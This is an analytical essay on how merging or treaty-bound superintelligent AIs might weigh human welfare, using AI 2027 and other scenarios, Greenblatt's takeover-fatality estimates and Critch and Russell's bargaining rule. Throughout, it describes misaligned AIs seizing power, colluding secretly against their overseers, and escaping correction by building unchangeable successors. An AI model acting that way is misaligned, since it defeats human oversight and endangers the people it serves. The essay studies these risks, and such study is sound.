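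AIs from rival companies may also be related. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, Chinese government hackers steal an American model's weights, and a Chinese company fine-tunes the model into its own system, Deep-1. Deep-1 is another competitor, but its chance of being aligned isn't independent of the American model's.

Suppose all 20 AIs come from just four base models, and AIs with the same base are either all aligned or all misaligned. The chance of at least one representative is then 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, because there are only four draws. If all 20 have the same base, the chance falls to 10%. Running more copies of a model doesn't raise it. *AI 2027* has 400,000 copies of one model running at once, but for this purpose they are closer to one party than to 400,000.

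Humans can also benefit when AIs succeed or fail together. If a training method works, every company can adopt it. In the 2026 scenario, an American company called Elaris Labs makes its model Elara-3 trustworthy partly by using a competitor's research into reading the internal workings of AIs. If humans need at least five allies among 20 AIs, they have a 10% chance of getting them when the AIs succeed or fail together, compared with 4% when the AIs are independent.

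Each AI's chance of being aligned may also depend on the number of competitors. The 2026 scenario predicts that companies in a closer race will spend less of their computing power on safety. If competition halves each AI's chance of being aligned to 5%, the chance that humans have at least one representative among 20 independent AIs drops from 88% to 64%, and the average weight of aligned AIs falls by half.

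### When the representative is weaker

Twenty AIs might not all survive long enough to bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a race in which the first powerful AI tries to disable the second before it has a defence. The first succeeds if

attack time < lag time + defence time

where the lag is the second AI's delay in getting started. To illustrate this, they suppose that someone expects a lag of months but thinks that attacks and defences take only days. On their example probabilities, the chance that one AI ends up in sole control is at least 92%. If we apply that figure to the 20 independent AIs, and assume that all 20 survive in the other 8% of cases, the chance that humans have a representative falls from 88% to about 16%.

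The model can't establish how likely a merger is, because it assumes the AIs can't avoid conflict by bargaining. But it shows that the number of AIs at the start may matter little if the leader can strike quickly.

An aligned AI may also be less capable than its rivals, because its makers have accepted limits on how it works. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 speeds up AI research by a factor of 70, while the more transparent Safer-1 speeds it up by a factor of 20. Suppose two of the 20 AIs are aligned and each has half the weight of every other AI. Their combined weight is 1/19 of the total, or about 5%, instead of the 10% they would have if all the AIs were weighted equally.

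A weaker AI would also find it harder to check the joint successor, as Gatlen points out in a response to *AI 2027*. If the weaker AI is the one representing humans, it might agree to a successor that gives human interests little or no weight.

Gatlen suggests that the AIs might prefer a lottery. In the example, a war has a 50% chance of destroying both, a 40% chance of leaving the stronger AI in control and a 10% chance of leaving the weaker one in control. The AIs could instead agree to delete one of them at random, with the stronger surviving 80% of the time, which keeps the war's four-to-one odds. The Nash solution would raise the weaker AI's chance of survival to 35%, because it splits the 50 percentage points saved by avoiding war equally. For humans represented by the weaker AI, either lottery would bring back the all-or-nothing gamble that having several AIs was supposed to avoid.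 Gatlen doubts that the AIs could enforce the agreement, since each would need to know that the other had really been deleted.

#### The cost of caring about people

Even a strong AI might get a worse deal when it represents humans, because it has more to lose from a war. In the earlier war example, fighting was worth 48% of the universe to A and 32% to B, and a deal gave A 58%. Now suppose that A represents humans, that a war would kill many of them, and that A would give up 20% of the universe to prevent those deaths. Its disagreement payoff falls from 0.48 to 0.28, so its share of a deal falls to ½ × (1 + 0.28 − 0.32), or 48%. A is as strong as before, but it gets a tenth of the universe less because it cares about the people a war would kill.

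In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, Agent-4 and Deep-2, an upgraded Deep-1, would probably lose a war against Elara-3 and the United States, but they have biological weapons and are less afraid of losing. Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and would rather have a small share for certain than risk everything, so Agent-4 and Deep-2 get three quarters of space.

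According to the scenario, misaligned AIs have two further advantages. They can exploit any technology in which attacking is easier than defending, and they don't have to ask permission before acting. An aligned AI has human help, and in the scenario Elara-3 catches up because the United States gives it far more computing power. An aligned AI can also prove its alignment more easily, because it doesn't have to keep a false story consistent.

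Having a representative also doesn't guarantee that the parties will reach a deal. Torges (2021) argued in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that aligning each AI with its own side isn't enough to prevent a catastrophic failure of bargaining between them. Two AIs that faithfully serve hostile governments could still fight, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry that humans would be civilian casualties of a long war between AIs even if many of the AIs were aligned.

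### Why a corrigible AI makes a poor partner

Many safety researchers want an AI to be corrigible, or open to correction by people, because its values may be wrong. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Wei Dai argued that corrigibility could disqualify an AI from a merger.

Suppose A is corrigible, B isn't, and they plan to build a joint successor. If A's overseers can change the successor, they can delete B's goal as soon as B has handed over its resources, so B would accept only a successor that nobody can change. But corrigibility, as Dai describes it, extends to an AI's successors. If A helped build something its overseers couldn't correct, it would be indirectly escaping their control, so no successor is acceptable to both A and B.

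Making B corrigible doesn't solve the problem if B answers to someone else. An AI under American control and one under Chinese control can't build a successor that either government may rewrite as it likes.

In a simple model, corrigibility first raises the share that B would ask for in such a merger, then makes the merger impossible. Let *r* be the probability that A's overseers later rewrite the successor and leave B with nothing. In the war example, B would get 42% of the universe from an ordinary deal. If *r* is 20%, B can ask for 52.5%, which is worth 0.525 × 0.8 = 0.42 to it. A might accept, since its side gets everything if the overseers break the deal. If *r* is above 68%, even a promise of the entire universe is worth less to B than the 32% it expects from war. Promising B a larger share would also increase *r*, because the overseers would gain more by taking it back.

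An AI that can't merge may lose more than one deal, because Dai also claimed that the ability to coordinate is probably an important part of what makes an AI competitive. If AIs that nobody can correct are able to merge and corrigible ones aren't, the AIs most likely to stay faithful to the people they represent may face a coalition they can't join.

If people keep control of their AI, it may therefore be excluded from the merger. If they give up control so that it can join, any mistake in its values becomes part of an agreement that they can't revise. Even an AI whose values are 90% accurate could leave people with nothing if it also values pictures of smiling faces, which take few resources to make.

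#### Keeping control of one side of the border

A treaty avoids some of this difficulty. If the AIs divide territory and keep their separate goals, B doesn't need to care who can rewrite A, as long as A can't break the treaty. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs build an enforcer designed to uphold the treaty despite any later orders or attempts to retrain it. Humans could still correct their own AI, but they would lose the power to change the enforcer.

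This gives a corrigible AI a reason to favour treaties that its rivals may not have. In the earlier comparison, policing a treaty used up 4% of the universe, and each AI might have preferred to merge and avoid that loss if it trusted the successor. People who think there is a one-in-ten chance that their AI has the wrong values should be willing to give up much more than 4% to be able to correct it later, though they still have to get the treaty's terms right the first time.

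#### Giving up control on purpose

An obedient AI can take part in a merger if its overseers order it to. The overseers would decide once that a particular successor was good enough and that they would never change it. In the 2026 scenario, Elara-3 reports its entire negotiation to the White House, which approves the deal.

This keeps the final decision with humans, but it doesn't ensure they understand what they are deciding. The other governments in the story sign the same public arms-control treaty without knowing that it also enforces a secret division of space. Even honest overseers would have to judge a successor designed by superintelligences, probably on the advice of one of those superintelligences.

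People might also have to decide whether to let their AI bind itself before they are confident of its values. It would be safest to keep the AI corrigible until then, but rivals can force an earlier decision. In *AI 2027*, Safer-4 receives an offer about three months after it first appears, when the people who built it still disagree about whether it is aligned.

#### Letting overseers change only the human part

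The successor could instead let humans correct its understanding of their interests but not change its other goals. If its utility function is *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂, A's overseers could edit *U*₁ but not the weights or *U*₂.

This would be hard to make safe for B. The overseers could scale up *U*₁ to raise its effective weight, or rewrite it to reward destroying paperclips. B would want a fixed scale and a ban on edits aimed at its own goal, and it would need to foresee any less obvious trick they might try with an AI's help.

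If two corrigible AIs have different overseers, the overseers could form a joint body that must approve any change. In the 2026 scenario, the United States does something similar on a small scale by offering close allies votes on certain high-stakes decisions about its AI. A joint body would make the AIs' promises more credible and represent more people. However, rival governments would have to agree to it first, and it would not address an AI that has no human overseers.

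### Three imagined bargains

*AI 2027* has two endings, which depend on whether the leading company keeps racing or slows down after finding signs of misalignment. The 2026 scenario adds a third outcome. All three include a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1, but its role varies.

| Scenario | Parties | What Consensus-1 pursues | What humans receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Agent-5 and the Chinese DeepCent-2, both misaligned | A compromise between its parents' goals | A brief period of abundance, then death |
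| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Safer-4, which serves its American overseers, and DeepCent-2, which is misaligned | Enforcement of a treaty that divides space | The Earth and most of space, under American leadership |
| The 2026 scenario | Elara-3, which serves the United States and its allies, and the misaligned Agent-4 and Deep-2 | Enforcement of arms control and a secret division of space | The Earth and a quarter of space |

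These illustrations don't support one another as independent forecasts would, because the main author of the 2026 scenario took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* and worked closely with two of its authors. He first tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it upheld the interests of many nations, but ran into problems with both. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they recommend neither ending of *AI 2027* and that the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), their organisation, the AI Futures Project, now proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040.

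Only the race ending has a merger in Dai's sense, and none of the merging AIs holds human interests. Consensus-1 gives human welfare zero weight, but it waits months before killing people because it wants to be sure of succeeding. In the meantime it provides cures for most diseases and a generous income for everyone, so people can't infer the weight on their welfare from how well they are treated during those months.

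In that ending, an AI called Agent-4 is successfully represented in a deal to which it isn't a party. Agent-4 had designed Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4, and Agent-5 pursues that goal in the negotiations. The Earth ends up close to Agent-4's idea of utopia. Humans had hoped to get the same from their own AI, but unlike Agent-4, they didn't understand how to build their interests into it.

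In the slowdown ending, humans have a real representative in Safer-4, but the Chinese government's AI, DeepCent-2, doesn't represent China in the negotiations. It secretly tells Safer-4 that it doesn't care about China and would let the Americans overthrow the government in exchange for a few extra percent of space. A coup planned by American and Chinese AIs later leads to democratic elections in China, so the future of its people depends on what Safer-4's overseers want for them.

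In both endings where an AI represents some humans, people survive under a treaty. Their AI keeps its own goals and looks after its own territory, which includes the Earth mainly because the other parties care little about it. None of the stories shows whether humans would be safe if their interests were one term in a merged AI's utility function.

The treaties also don't specify who controls the human share. Kokotajlo and colleagues think that in the slowdown ending, the committee that oversees Safer-4 could plausibly either hand its power to elected institutions or keep it indefinitely. If the committee keeps it, most people will owe their place in the bargain to an AI that answers to the committee rather than to them.

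## What a small weight would secure, and whether it would last

A merged utility function may give human welfare only a small indirect weight, either because one party cares slightly about people or because the AI that represents them is weak. A weight isn't a share of resources, so a weight of 2% might bring humans 2% of the universe, nothing at all, or something small that matters enormously to them, such as a planet they can live on. The outcome depends on how human welfare rises with resources and on what else the successor could do with those resources.

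### What the successor would give

Let total resources equal 1, and let *h* be the part that the successor uses for humans, which leaves 1 − *h* for the other goals. Assume that those goals are linear, so the successor always has a use for more matter. If human welfare *H* has weight *w* and the other goals together have weight 1 − *w*, the successor picks the *h* that maximises

*wH*(*h*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *h*)

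If human welfare is linear too, so that *H*(*h*) = *h*, the side with the larger weight gets everything, as with paperclips and thumbtacks. Humans therefore get nothing at any *w* below one half, even 0.49.

If human welfare is the logarithm of *h*, the first few resources matter most. Giving humans one more unit adds *w*/*h* to the merged utility. This gain shrinks as *h* grows, and the successor stops giving humans more when it equals 1 − *w*. Humans then get a share of *w*/(1 − *w*), or everything once *w* reaches one half. A weight of 2% gives them just over 2% of all resources, and a weight of a billionth gives them about a billionth.

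This is too generous to humans, because with logarithmic welfare no saving could justify leaving them with nothing. A curve that has diminishing returns and keeps *H* on its earlier scale from 0 to 1 is *H*(*h*) = log(1 + *h*/*s*) / log(1 + 1/*s*). Returns diminish sooner when *s* is smaller. If *s* is a billionth, a weight of 2% gives humans about 0.1% of resources, and a weight below about 2 in 100 million gives them nothing.

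A habitable Earth is different again, because half the necessary sunlight doesn't make half a habitable planet. Suppose that keeping Earth habitable uses a fraction *k* of all resources and raises human welfare by *v*, and that anything less is useless. The successor keeps Earth only if

*wv* > (1 − *w*)*k*

If *k* is a billionth and *v* is 1, any weight above about a billionth is enough.

| Weight on human welfare | Linear welfare | Logarithmic welfare | Habitable Earth that costs a billionth |
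|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Everything | Everything | Humans keep it |
| 2% | Nothing | About 2% | Humans keep it |
| One in a million | Nothing | About a millionth | Humans keep it |
| One in ten billion | Nothing | About a ten-billionth | Humans lose it |

The value of *v* depends on what the party that cares about humans wants for them. If it wants as many happy human lives as possible, anywhere in the universe, Earth provides only about a billionth of what it wants. Then *v* roughly equals *k*, and the successor keeps Earth only if *w* is above one half. At low weights, existing people are safer with a party that mainly wants them not to die than with one that wants as many happy human lives as possible.

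A commenter on Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, illustrated the modest kind of concern with a hypothetical AI that loses 1 unit of utility for each living human it kills, gains 10 units from each star it gives to humans, and gains 1,000 from each star it uses itself. Killing 8 billion people would lose it as much utility as it gets from using 8 million stars, so it would give up the whole Solar System to avoid killing them. But it would never give people a star they didn't need, because it values its own use of the star a hundred times as much. The commenter thought training had only about a 1% chance of producing such preferences.

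### The price of Earth

The usual estimate of *k* starts with sunlight. An advanced civilisation might surround the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures nearly all its light. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* puts the fraction of the Sun's light that falls on Earth at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or slightly less than half a billionth. This is Earth's cross-section divided by the area of a sphere with the radius of Earth's orbit. If the builder left a hole in the shell for Earth, it would lose that fraction of the energy it could collect.

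Yudkowsky was arguing that people aren't protected just because sparing them would take few resources. The same fraction of businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it. In the formula, if *w* is zero, the successor takes Earth's sunlight no matter how small *k* is. Earth wouldn't be spared by luck, either. "To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the standard designs for harvesting the Sun leave Earth little light unless the builder goes out of its way to provide some.

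The Sun may also be more valuable for its mass than for its light. The essay *on eating the sun* describes it as a store of mass that holds the vast majority of all matter within four light-years of Earth. A successor that wanted this mass for computers would lose much more by leaving the Sun alone than by leaving a hole in a shell around it.

It could take the Sun apart and light Earth with a lamp instead. Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. A fusion-powered lamp of that strength would use about 9 million tonnes of hydrogen a year, so a billion years' supply would be roughly four trillionths of the Sun's mass. This estimate covers only the fuel, not the lamp itself or any waste.

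Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass, so a successor that could use only the Solar System, and wanted matter rather than light, would give up a share thousands of times larger than Yudkowsky's fraction by sparing Earth. If it could reach the rest of the galaxy, which has at least 100 billion stars, it could spare the Sun and all its planets and give up less than a hundred-billionth of the total.

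#### Heat and delay

A successor that wanted to expand quickly would probably begin on Earth, where the factories already are, and its industry would heat the planet. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space. Civilisation now uses about 20 terawatts. If industry on the ground grew to 1,200 terawatts, or 1% of the sunlight absorbed, its waste heat would warm the planet about as strongly as the greenhouse gases people have added so far.

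An object radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. To raise the Earth's average surface temperature from 15°C to 100°C, industry would have to release nearly twice as much heat as Earth now absorbs from the Sun, or about 11,000 times today's energy use. Extra water vapour would trap heat, so the real figure is lower. If industry doubled every year, it would pass the 1% mark in six years and heat the surface to 100°C in less than fourteen.

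To keep Earth habitable, the successor would have to stop growing on the ground at around 1,000 terawatts and make its next seven or eight doublings in space. If each doubling took four days longer there, the total delay would be about a month.

A month's delay matters only because distant galaxies are moving out of reach as the universe expands. If everything now reachable slipped away at a steady rate over 10 billion years, a year's delay would lose one ten-billionth of it, and a month's delay less than a hundred-billionth. Greenblatt estimated that sparing humans would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, losing them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

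Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, gave similar numbers in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post by Nate Soares. Christiano guessed that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans, and that keeping Earth livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year.

Soares pointed out that living things can be burned as fuel. He recalled, without rechecking, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If so, burning the whole biosphere would give the successor a one-time gain equal to about ten days of Earth's sunlight. Christiano called this a rounding error compared with the loss from delay.

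These figures are rough estimates for machines no one has built. But an indirect weight of 2% would cover the highest of them several thousand times over. The uncertainty does matter for weights near a billionth.

#### Cheaper ways to keep people alive

A successor that only has to keep people alive doesn't need to preserve Earth. Greenblatt notes that an AI that cares very slightly about people might boil the oceans and house people in shelters, or scan their brains and run them as software (uploading). Shelters would take fewer resources than preserving Earth, and he thinks uploads might take around a trillionth of available resources or less. He counts an upload as a death if the person would reject it on reflection. Ordinary bodies also need little power. Yudkowsky estimates 100 watts per human body, which makes 800 gigawatts for everyone alive, or about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight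 that reaches Earth.

These alternatives raise the weight humans need to keep Earth. Suppose the successor's utility function assigns 1 to humanity on a habitable Earth and 0.999 to humanity as uploads. Choosing Earth then adds only 0.001 to *H* and still uses about a billionth of resources. Humans keep Earth only if 0.001*w* is more than about a billionth, so *w* must be above about one in a million, a thousand times the weight needed when the alternative was extinction. If the successor valued uploads and Earth equally, no weight would be enough to save Earth.

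Whether humans keep a habitable planet may depend less on how much weight they are given than on whether the party that cares about them understands that they want to stay there.

#### When the price rises

Greenblatt lists three situations in which very slight concern wouldn't be enough, even though the resources involved are trivial. One is when the AI is impatient. If it values everything 10% less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay reduces the value of everything it wants by about 0.9%, so humans would need a weight of nearly 1% for it to accept the delay. Greenblatt adds that such an AI has less reason to seize power, since much of the value would be gone before it finished.

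Another danger is a race between AIs that can't coordinate. Suppose two equal rivals double their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to spare the oceans, leaving the other twice as large. If they end up with resources in proportion to their size, the share of the AI that paused falls from a half to a third. Christiano considered conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, because a lead of a few days hardly changes the total resources but can greatly change how they are divided.

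A merger would remove this pressure, since a joint successor has no rival to race. As in the exclusion argument, cooperation among AIs endangers humans if none of the AIs cares about them. But if one of them cares even slightly, humans are probably better off when the AIs merge than when they compete, because merging can reduce what the AIs give up by leaving Earth to humans, from a large fraction of everything to about a billionth.

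The last of Greenblatt's situations is neglect. People and organisations rarely act on goals that are tiny, need few resources and are unrelated to anything else they are doing. He thinks it possible but unlikely that AIs would have a slight wish to keep humans alive, know that they had it, and never act on it.

### Would AIs care even slightly?

Humans have a good chance of survival if *w* is above about a billionth, and almost none if it is zero, according to these estimates of the resources this would take. One way to raise *w* is to deliberately build concern for humans into an AI. Christiano and Greenblatt argue that some concern is also likely to arise by accident, even in AIs that have escaped their makers' control.

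Christiano's main evidence is that people care at least a little about all sorts of things. They spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's income, which is about $100 a year, on protecting the environment, honouring gods most of them don't believe in, and giving fictional characters good endings. He sees many plausible ways for an AI to develop some feeling about the civilisation that created it and that it has always dealt with, particularly if training gives it messy preferences. He could imagine putting the chance of some concern as low as 50%, but not 10%.

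Christiano argues that an AI would have so little to gain from killing humans that even a very weak preference about them would outweigh the resources it could get by doing so. That preference might be hostile, however, and a weak dislike could be as decisive as a weak affection.

Greenblatt estimates the chances that a small motive would keep humans alive, in what he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He assumes that misaligned AIs, which act against their makers' intentions, have taken effectively all power. He thinks there is an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, counting both outside incentives and their own concern for humans, and about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. Combining these gives roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He also sees perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger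 motive, where the AIs would devote more than a thousandth of their resources to it.

He still expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%, partly because AIs might kill people while taking power. Willingness to give humans a billionth of resources wouldn't prevent that, since killing people might substantially improve an AI's chance of winning. Slight concern for humans would help mostly after the AIs have reached a secure settlement, and humans have to survive until then.

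#### Soares's objections

Soares doubts that the concern would exist at all. He argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that getting an AI to care about humans even a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it fully, if the concern has to survive as the AI grows more capable and reflects on its values. He and Yudkowsky extended the argument in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suspect that the human habit of caring slightly about almost anything is a quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and a tribal past, and they don't expect AIs to pick up preferences from every idea in their training data.

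His other objection is that an AI might care about something that only resembles humans. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, if they had the technology. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might make similar improvements. In his replies to Christiano, Soares said he found it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. But he expected the result to be an optimised copy of humanity, which he didn't count as survival.

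Yudkowsky and Soares give examples of how such concern could go wrong. An AI might grant every wish that fits within a small energy budget, including someone's wish for the end of humanity. It might hold people forever to the moral standards of the 2020s. It might decide that all animals are people to about the same degree, and build a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous. They offer these as illustrations, not forecasts. They claim that an AI with some humanlike values differs from an AI that gives human values a low weight.

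The same distinction appears in the formula for the joint utility function. Suppose an AI values ordinary humans at 0.9 and an edited, more agreeable version at 1. If editing people takes almost no resources, the AI edits them whether its concern for humans has a weight of a billionth or a half. A larger weight would produce more edited people in better surroundings. So the weight on *H*, which measures what humans themselves would count as doing well, could be zero even if the AI devotes many resources to humans as it would prefer them to be.

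Christiano has replied that ordinary kindness is less fragile than Soares supposes. Someone who tries to help weaker creatures and finds that they hate the proposed help will usually try something else. Unlike a mosquito or a cow, people can tell an AI that they don't want it to edit them. This answer seems good, but it assumes that the AI cares about what humans want. An AI that likes having humans around, as people like having horses around, would have no particular reason to ask them what they want.

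Little evidence supports any of this. Humans are the only highly intelligent creatures anyone has observed, and we can't tell from one example whether their wide-ranging sympathies are typical. The commenter who described the AI with 1 unit of regret per human accepted most of Greenblatt's reasoning but put the chance that AIs would have any motive to keep people alive at no more than 10–15%, while Greenblatt put it at 85%. They disagree almost entirely because they make different guesses about minds that don't exist yet.

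In a merger, only one AI has to care about humans for their welfare to get some weight. If 20 AIs have equal weights and only one cares about humans, it has to give human welfare a weight of only about one in 50 million for the merged utility function to give it an indirect weight of one billionth. Including more AIs with independent histories makes it more likely that at least one cares this much, but also that one wants people dead or wants to improve them.

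### Weights that move

If human welfare gets enough weight at the start, the successor will normally want to keep that weight, because an agent that maximises a utility function would expect to do worse by that function if it changed the function. But the parties would have wanted one kind of change from the beginning, and it could reduce the human weight almost to nothing.

The fixed weights of Harsanyi's theorem no longer work when the parties have different beliefs. Critch and Russell worked out what replaces them.

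#### Betting on a cake

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, Bob is 90% sure it will be green, and each knows what the other thinks.

If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose instead that they tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice is 90% sure it is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this plan, although only one of them will get any cake.

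A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum can't follow that policy. With equal weights, cutting the cake in half scores 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 and giving it all to one person scores 0.5 × 30 = 15, so the robot always cuts it in half. If Alice's weight is above two thirds, the robot gives her the whole cake whatever its colour. Critch and Russell proved that every policy based on fixed weights leaves at least one of the two people expecting less than 27.

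The robot needs to change the weights once it sees the cake. If the weights start at 0.5 each and the cake is red, the robot multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9, the probability she gave to red, and Bob's by 0.1. That leaves 0.45 and 0.05, which are in the same ratio as 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 for cutting it in half.

#### The general rule

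Critch and Russell proved that the same rule holds for any sequence of observations and decisions. A policy is Pareto-optimal for two parties only if, for some starting weights, the successor chooses each action to maximise

*w*₁ × *P*₁(*o*) × *E*₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂ × *P*₂(*o*) × *E*₂[*U*₂]

Here *o* stands for everything the successor has observed. *P*₁(*o*) is the probability that the first party's original beliefs gave to those observations, given the successor's actions. *E*₁[*U*₁] is the utility that the first party would now expect from the action. The terms for the second party are defined the same way. The successor therefore judges each party's interests by that party's beliefs, and moves weight towards whichever party has predicted better.

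To see why, suppose the successor makes a single observation before it acts. When the parties sign the agreement, each calculates its expected utility by multiplying its own probability for each possible observation by the utility that would follow, then adding the results. The weighted total for both parties is therefore a sum with one term for each possible observation. Because the successor can choose a different action after each observation, it maximises the total by maximising each term separately, and each term contains both parties' probabilities for that observation.

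The calculation looks like the standard way of updating beliefs on evidence, as if the weights were the probabilities that each party is right about the world. But the successor also gives more resources to the party that turns out to be right, because each party agreed to accept less in circumstances it thought unlikely in return for more in circumstances it thought likely.

#### How fast a weight can fall

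This could be dangerous for humans. Suppose their representative AI starts with half the weight, and its rival is a slightly better forecaster. The representative gave each of the successor's observations a probability of 0.5, and the rival gave each 0.6. Each observation then multiplies the ratio of the representative's weight to the rival's by 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. After 20 observations the ratio is about 0.026, and the representative has about 2.5% of the weight.

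| Observations | Representative's weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 20 | 2.5% |
| 50 | 0.01% |
| 114 | Less than a billionth |

With linear goals, the representative's side would lose everything after the first observation, when its weight fell below one half. If it wanted only a habitable Earth, and that required a billionth of the resources, Earth would remain safe for the first 113 observations.

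This is a harsh example, because the rival did better on every observation. Suppose instead that the successor watches a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The rival knows this, while the representative thinks the coin is fair. The rival gains weight on heads but loses it on tails, to which it gave only a 40% chance. After a typical run of 12 heads and 8 tails, the representative still has 40% of the weight. Reducing that to a billionth would take roughly 1,000 tosses. A successor that ran a civilisation would make that many observations very quickly, though many would have no bearing on the parties' disagreements.

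A single overconfident belief can reduce a party's weight more than any number of slightly inaccurate ones. If a party assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, the rule multiplies the party's weight by zero, and no later event can restore it.

The risk falls mainly on parties that forecast badly. Two superintelligences that had shared their data would probably agree about most things, so their weights would hardly change. A human government that signed for itself, or a representative AI that its makers had kept weaker than its rivals, would be at greater risk. If human welfare counts only because a powerful AI cares about it slightly, then the weight given to human welfare rises and falls with the weight given to that AI.

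#### How humans could keep their weight

If both parties start with the same beliefs, they give the same probability to every observation. The rule then multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio never changes. Harsanyi's fixed weights are thus a special case of Critch and Russell's rule. Humans could therefore protect their relative weight by adopting the better forecasts before they sign the agreement.

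Sensible parties should resolve much of their disagreement as they negotiate anyway. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the work, noted that people change their minds during a negotiation when they learn what the other side believes. The theorem applies to the disagreement that remains when each side knows the other's views and still doesn't want to change its own. Humans who know that a superintelligence predicts much better than they do have little reason to stick to their own forecasts.

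Humans have a reason to distrust the forecasts an AI system reports, because its weight would grow if it could persuade them to sign with false beliefs while it kept accurate ones. One defence is to write a single set of forecasts into the agreement and have the successor apply it to both parties. The weights would then stay fixed even if the forecasts were wrong, though the successor could still make bad decisions based on them. Critch and Russell suggest that future work could study parties that share information in exchange for an adjustment to the weights, so humans might also give up some of their starting weight in return for honest forecasts.

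Humans don't have to accept the rival's forecasts completely. If they give a 1% chance to the rival's whole view of the world being right and a 99% chance to their own, they give every outcome at least a hundredth of the probability that the rival gives it. The ratio of their weight to the rival's can therefore never fall below a hundredth of its starting value. If they begin with half the weight, they always keep at least about 1%, which is 10 million times the estimated weight needed to save Earth. Giving the rival's view a small chance at the start is therefore enough to save the planet, provided that the successor treats a habitable Earth as an indivisible good rather than as one more use of resources.

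The parties could also leave some things out of the bet. Alice and Bob could agree that each gets at least a slice of cake, whatever its colour. Similarly, humans could ask for a clause that keeps Earth habitable however badly their forecasts turn out. By their own beliefs, they might be giving up a little, as Alice and Bob do when they settle for 20 each instead of 27. But the clause would take only about a billionth of the rival's resources even if the rival won every bet, so the rival should ask for very little in return. Someone at the negotiations would have to be willing to ask for the clause.

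## Reasons for AIs to count people who are not at the table

A clause that keeps Earth habitable takes very little from anyone, but some party has to want it. If none does and humans aren't parties themselves, humans have zero weight, and a merged AI with linear goals would use the Earth for something else.

Several writers have looked for reasons that even AIs like these might treat humans well. These all involve beings outside the bargain, whom the AIs may never meet: distant minds that reason as the AIs do, humans in a luckier version of history, or a civilisation stronger than the AIs. Whether an AI would act on such reasons depends on how it makes decisions as well as on its goals.

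### Agents that reason alike

Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* starts with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each receive a letter and must answer C or D without talking to one another. Answering C earns each of the other players $2, while answering D earns the player $5. Each player therefore gets $5 more by answering D, whatever the others do, but they all get $38 if everyone answers C and only $5 if everyone answers D.

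If the players know that they think alike about such puzzles, a player who chooses C can expect most of the others to do the same. Each player's choice is evidence about the others' choices, even though it doesn't cause them. Hofstadter called cooperation on these grounds superrationality. Causal decision theory, which judges an act only by its effects, still recommends D, so this argument gives an AI that follows that theory no reason to choose C.

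Oesterheld applies the idea to a universe, or a collection of universes, so large that it contains many agents who reason alike but want different things. Suppose each agent can either gain *b* for its own goal or give *B* to a randomly chosen member of the group. If they all decide alike, either all give or none do. When all give, each receives one gift on average, so each expects *B*. Giving is therefore better whenever *B* is larger than *b*.

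An agent that follows this rule no longer favours its own goal. Oesterheld uses a version of Harsanyi's theorem to argue that everyone in the group should maximise the same weighted sum of all their utility functions. This sum resembles Dai's joint utility function, except that nobody negotiates it or inspects anybody's code. He argues that the weights should be impartial. An agent that gave its own goal extra weight would pass up some chances to give others slightly more than it lost, and the others, because they decide the same way, would pass up the same chances to help it. He is moderately confident that biased weights always waste some possible gains, but he has no formal proof.

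The argument has demanding premises. The AI has to care about what happens in places it can never reach. This is true of an AI that wants paperclips everywhere, but not of one that wants only its own reward. The AI also has to guess what distant agents want without ever hearing from them.

#### Whose goals enter the sum

Agents in the sum don't have to be able to repay each other. In a long ladder of agents where each can help only those below it, an agent that doesn't know its own rung can expect someone above it to reason as it does. This gives it a reason to help those below, even though they can do nothing for it. That sounds promising for humans, who may have nothing to offer a superintelligence.

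But Oesterheld allows a superrational agent to exclude one group, those who don't reason superrationally. Other superrational agents will probably make the same choice, and they will still include the agent because it is superrational too. The excluded beings therefore count only if some superrational agent cares about them.

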